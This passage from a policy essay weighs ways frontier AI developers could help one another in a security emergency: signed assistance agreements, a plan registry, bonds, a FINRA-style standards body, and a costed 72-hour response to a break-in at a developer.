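The council would also need contact with the companies that rely on its members' models. If a compromised model has to go offline, a bank or hospital may need an hour to switch to something else. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which T&D World describes as turning its attention to AI threats, could pass on warnings of a shutdown.

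### An agreement signed in advance

A signed agreement would probably help more than a council in the first hours of an emergency. Developers could copy several terms from utilities' agreements. The host would pay from the moment the helper started preparing, each company would supervise its own staff, and the helper could refuse to send staff or recall those it had sent.

Other terms would have to be new. Visitors should see only the systems the host opens to them, and should stay off competing projects for an agreed period afterwards. The host should be able to reject a particular engineer or ask for an independent investigator instead. The agreement also needs to specify who pays if a visitor accidentally deletes evidence or lets a model escape. Without these terms, a host might decide it is better off without a rival's help.

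Developers who want antitrust protection in emergencies that the 2015 cyber law doesn't cover could wait for the 2026 bill or seek protection under the Defense Production Act. Thomas proposes that the President use the Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would exempt them from antitrust liability. He intends the agreement for setting standards, but it seems equally suitable for emergency help.

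Mengesha would go further and create a public registry where developers, cloud companies and agencies file what they would do in specified scenarios, what would trigger those actions and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff could then spot, for example, that four developers were all counting on the same cloud company for spare chips. Filing plans might also make companies more willing to act. In experiments where players must contribute enough to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapses if they don't know how much is enough, partly because each player doubts that the others will contribute.

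A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised. In the model, a company would rather bear an unreimbursed cost of 5 than lose a bond of 6, even if refusing would not get it excluded. But someone would have to decide whether a refusal was justified, and that is as hard to judge when a company refuses to send engineers as when a utility refuses to send line crews. A narrow trigger would make the decision easier, as it does in the utilities' transformer contract. Companies may still resist, because a vague promise leaves them more freedom than a published plan.

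### A supervised standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal for a mixed system. He wants a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates US securities brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

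In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that developers at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The proposed body would also work with developers on critical flaws found after release, and it could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

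Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). That month, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the White House was considering a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

Thomas proposes that every developer appoint a safety officer and that the officers form a committee, modelled on one at NERC. In a crisis, the officers would already know each other and could serve as emergency contacts. The standards body could also require each developer to sign an assistance agreement before releasing a frontier model. This would be a modest extension, since Google's version of that body would already check that companies have incident response plans.

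Critics disagree about how much power such a body should have. The Cato Institute does not object to private experts writing tests and auditing companies, but argues that a public agency must control decisions to punish a company or block its product. It cites a case in which the D.C. Circuit found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that ordered a model offline at midnight might face the same legal challenge, so the supervising agency would need someone on call who could confirm the order within hours.

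Politics could still influence that arrangement, because the agency makes the final decision. Thomas would limit the risk with a board made up mostly of independent members whom the President couldn't remove. But the board would need government backing to impose a slowdown, so it couldn't fully protect developers from an administration that wanted to favour one of them.

### A compromised developer and 72 hours

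Suppose a developer finds at 6 p.m. on a Friday that an intruder has broken into the computers it is using to train an unreleased model. It doesn't know whether the intruder copied the model or changed it. It wants 15 outside investigators and 1,000 trustworthy AI chips for 72 hours.

The three-day investigation would cost about $486,000, which is small for a company that trains frontier models. Thomas uses $1 million a year, or about $500 an hour, as a benchmark for a top AI engineer's pay. At that rate, the investigators' time would cost $270,000 if each worked 36 hours over the three days. The chips would cost another $216,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

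The table compares an industry-led response, with an agreement already in place, with a government-directed one under current law. The timings are guesses.

| Time | Industry-led | Government-directed |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 hours | The developer calls the other companies' contacts and independent investigators | The developer reports the break-in, and agencies decide who leads |
| 6 to 24 hours | Investigators start work, and a cloud company provides isolated chips | Federal cyber experts arrive, and officials seek priority access to chips |
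| 24 to 72 hours | The team looks for changes to the model and warns other developers | Officials compare the attack with intelligence and decide whether to restrict the model |
| Main weakness | Anyone can refuse | Officials may lack model specialists and can't clearly order rivals to send them |

Industry would probably get the right people to work sooner, but only if it had already signed the agreement. Otherwise, its lawyers could spend much of the weekend negotiating confidentiality and liability. The government would also need contracts ready, which the Army Corps lacked in Puerto Rico.

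The two responses would work better together. Independent investigators could examine the model, and rivals could send a few specialists, who would have no access to the model, to work on the intruder's software. Federal experts could identify the attacker and warn companies outside the agreement.

Five companies that could each spare three specialists would normally be able to fill all 15 places. But if the intruder used a flaw in software that most developers share, and three of the companies had to check their own systems first, the other two could send only six people. A government order couldn't supply the missing nine, but a paid reserve of independent investigators might.

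But if the developer hid the break-in, or insisted on continuing to train a model that might no longer be safe, other companies could only offer help and stop sharing information with it. They couldn't enter its data centre or make it stop training. To do that, a public authority would need the legal power to act within hours and enough technical advice to know when to use it.
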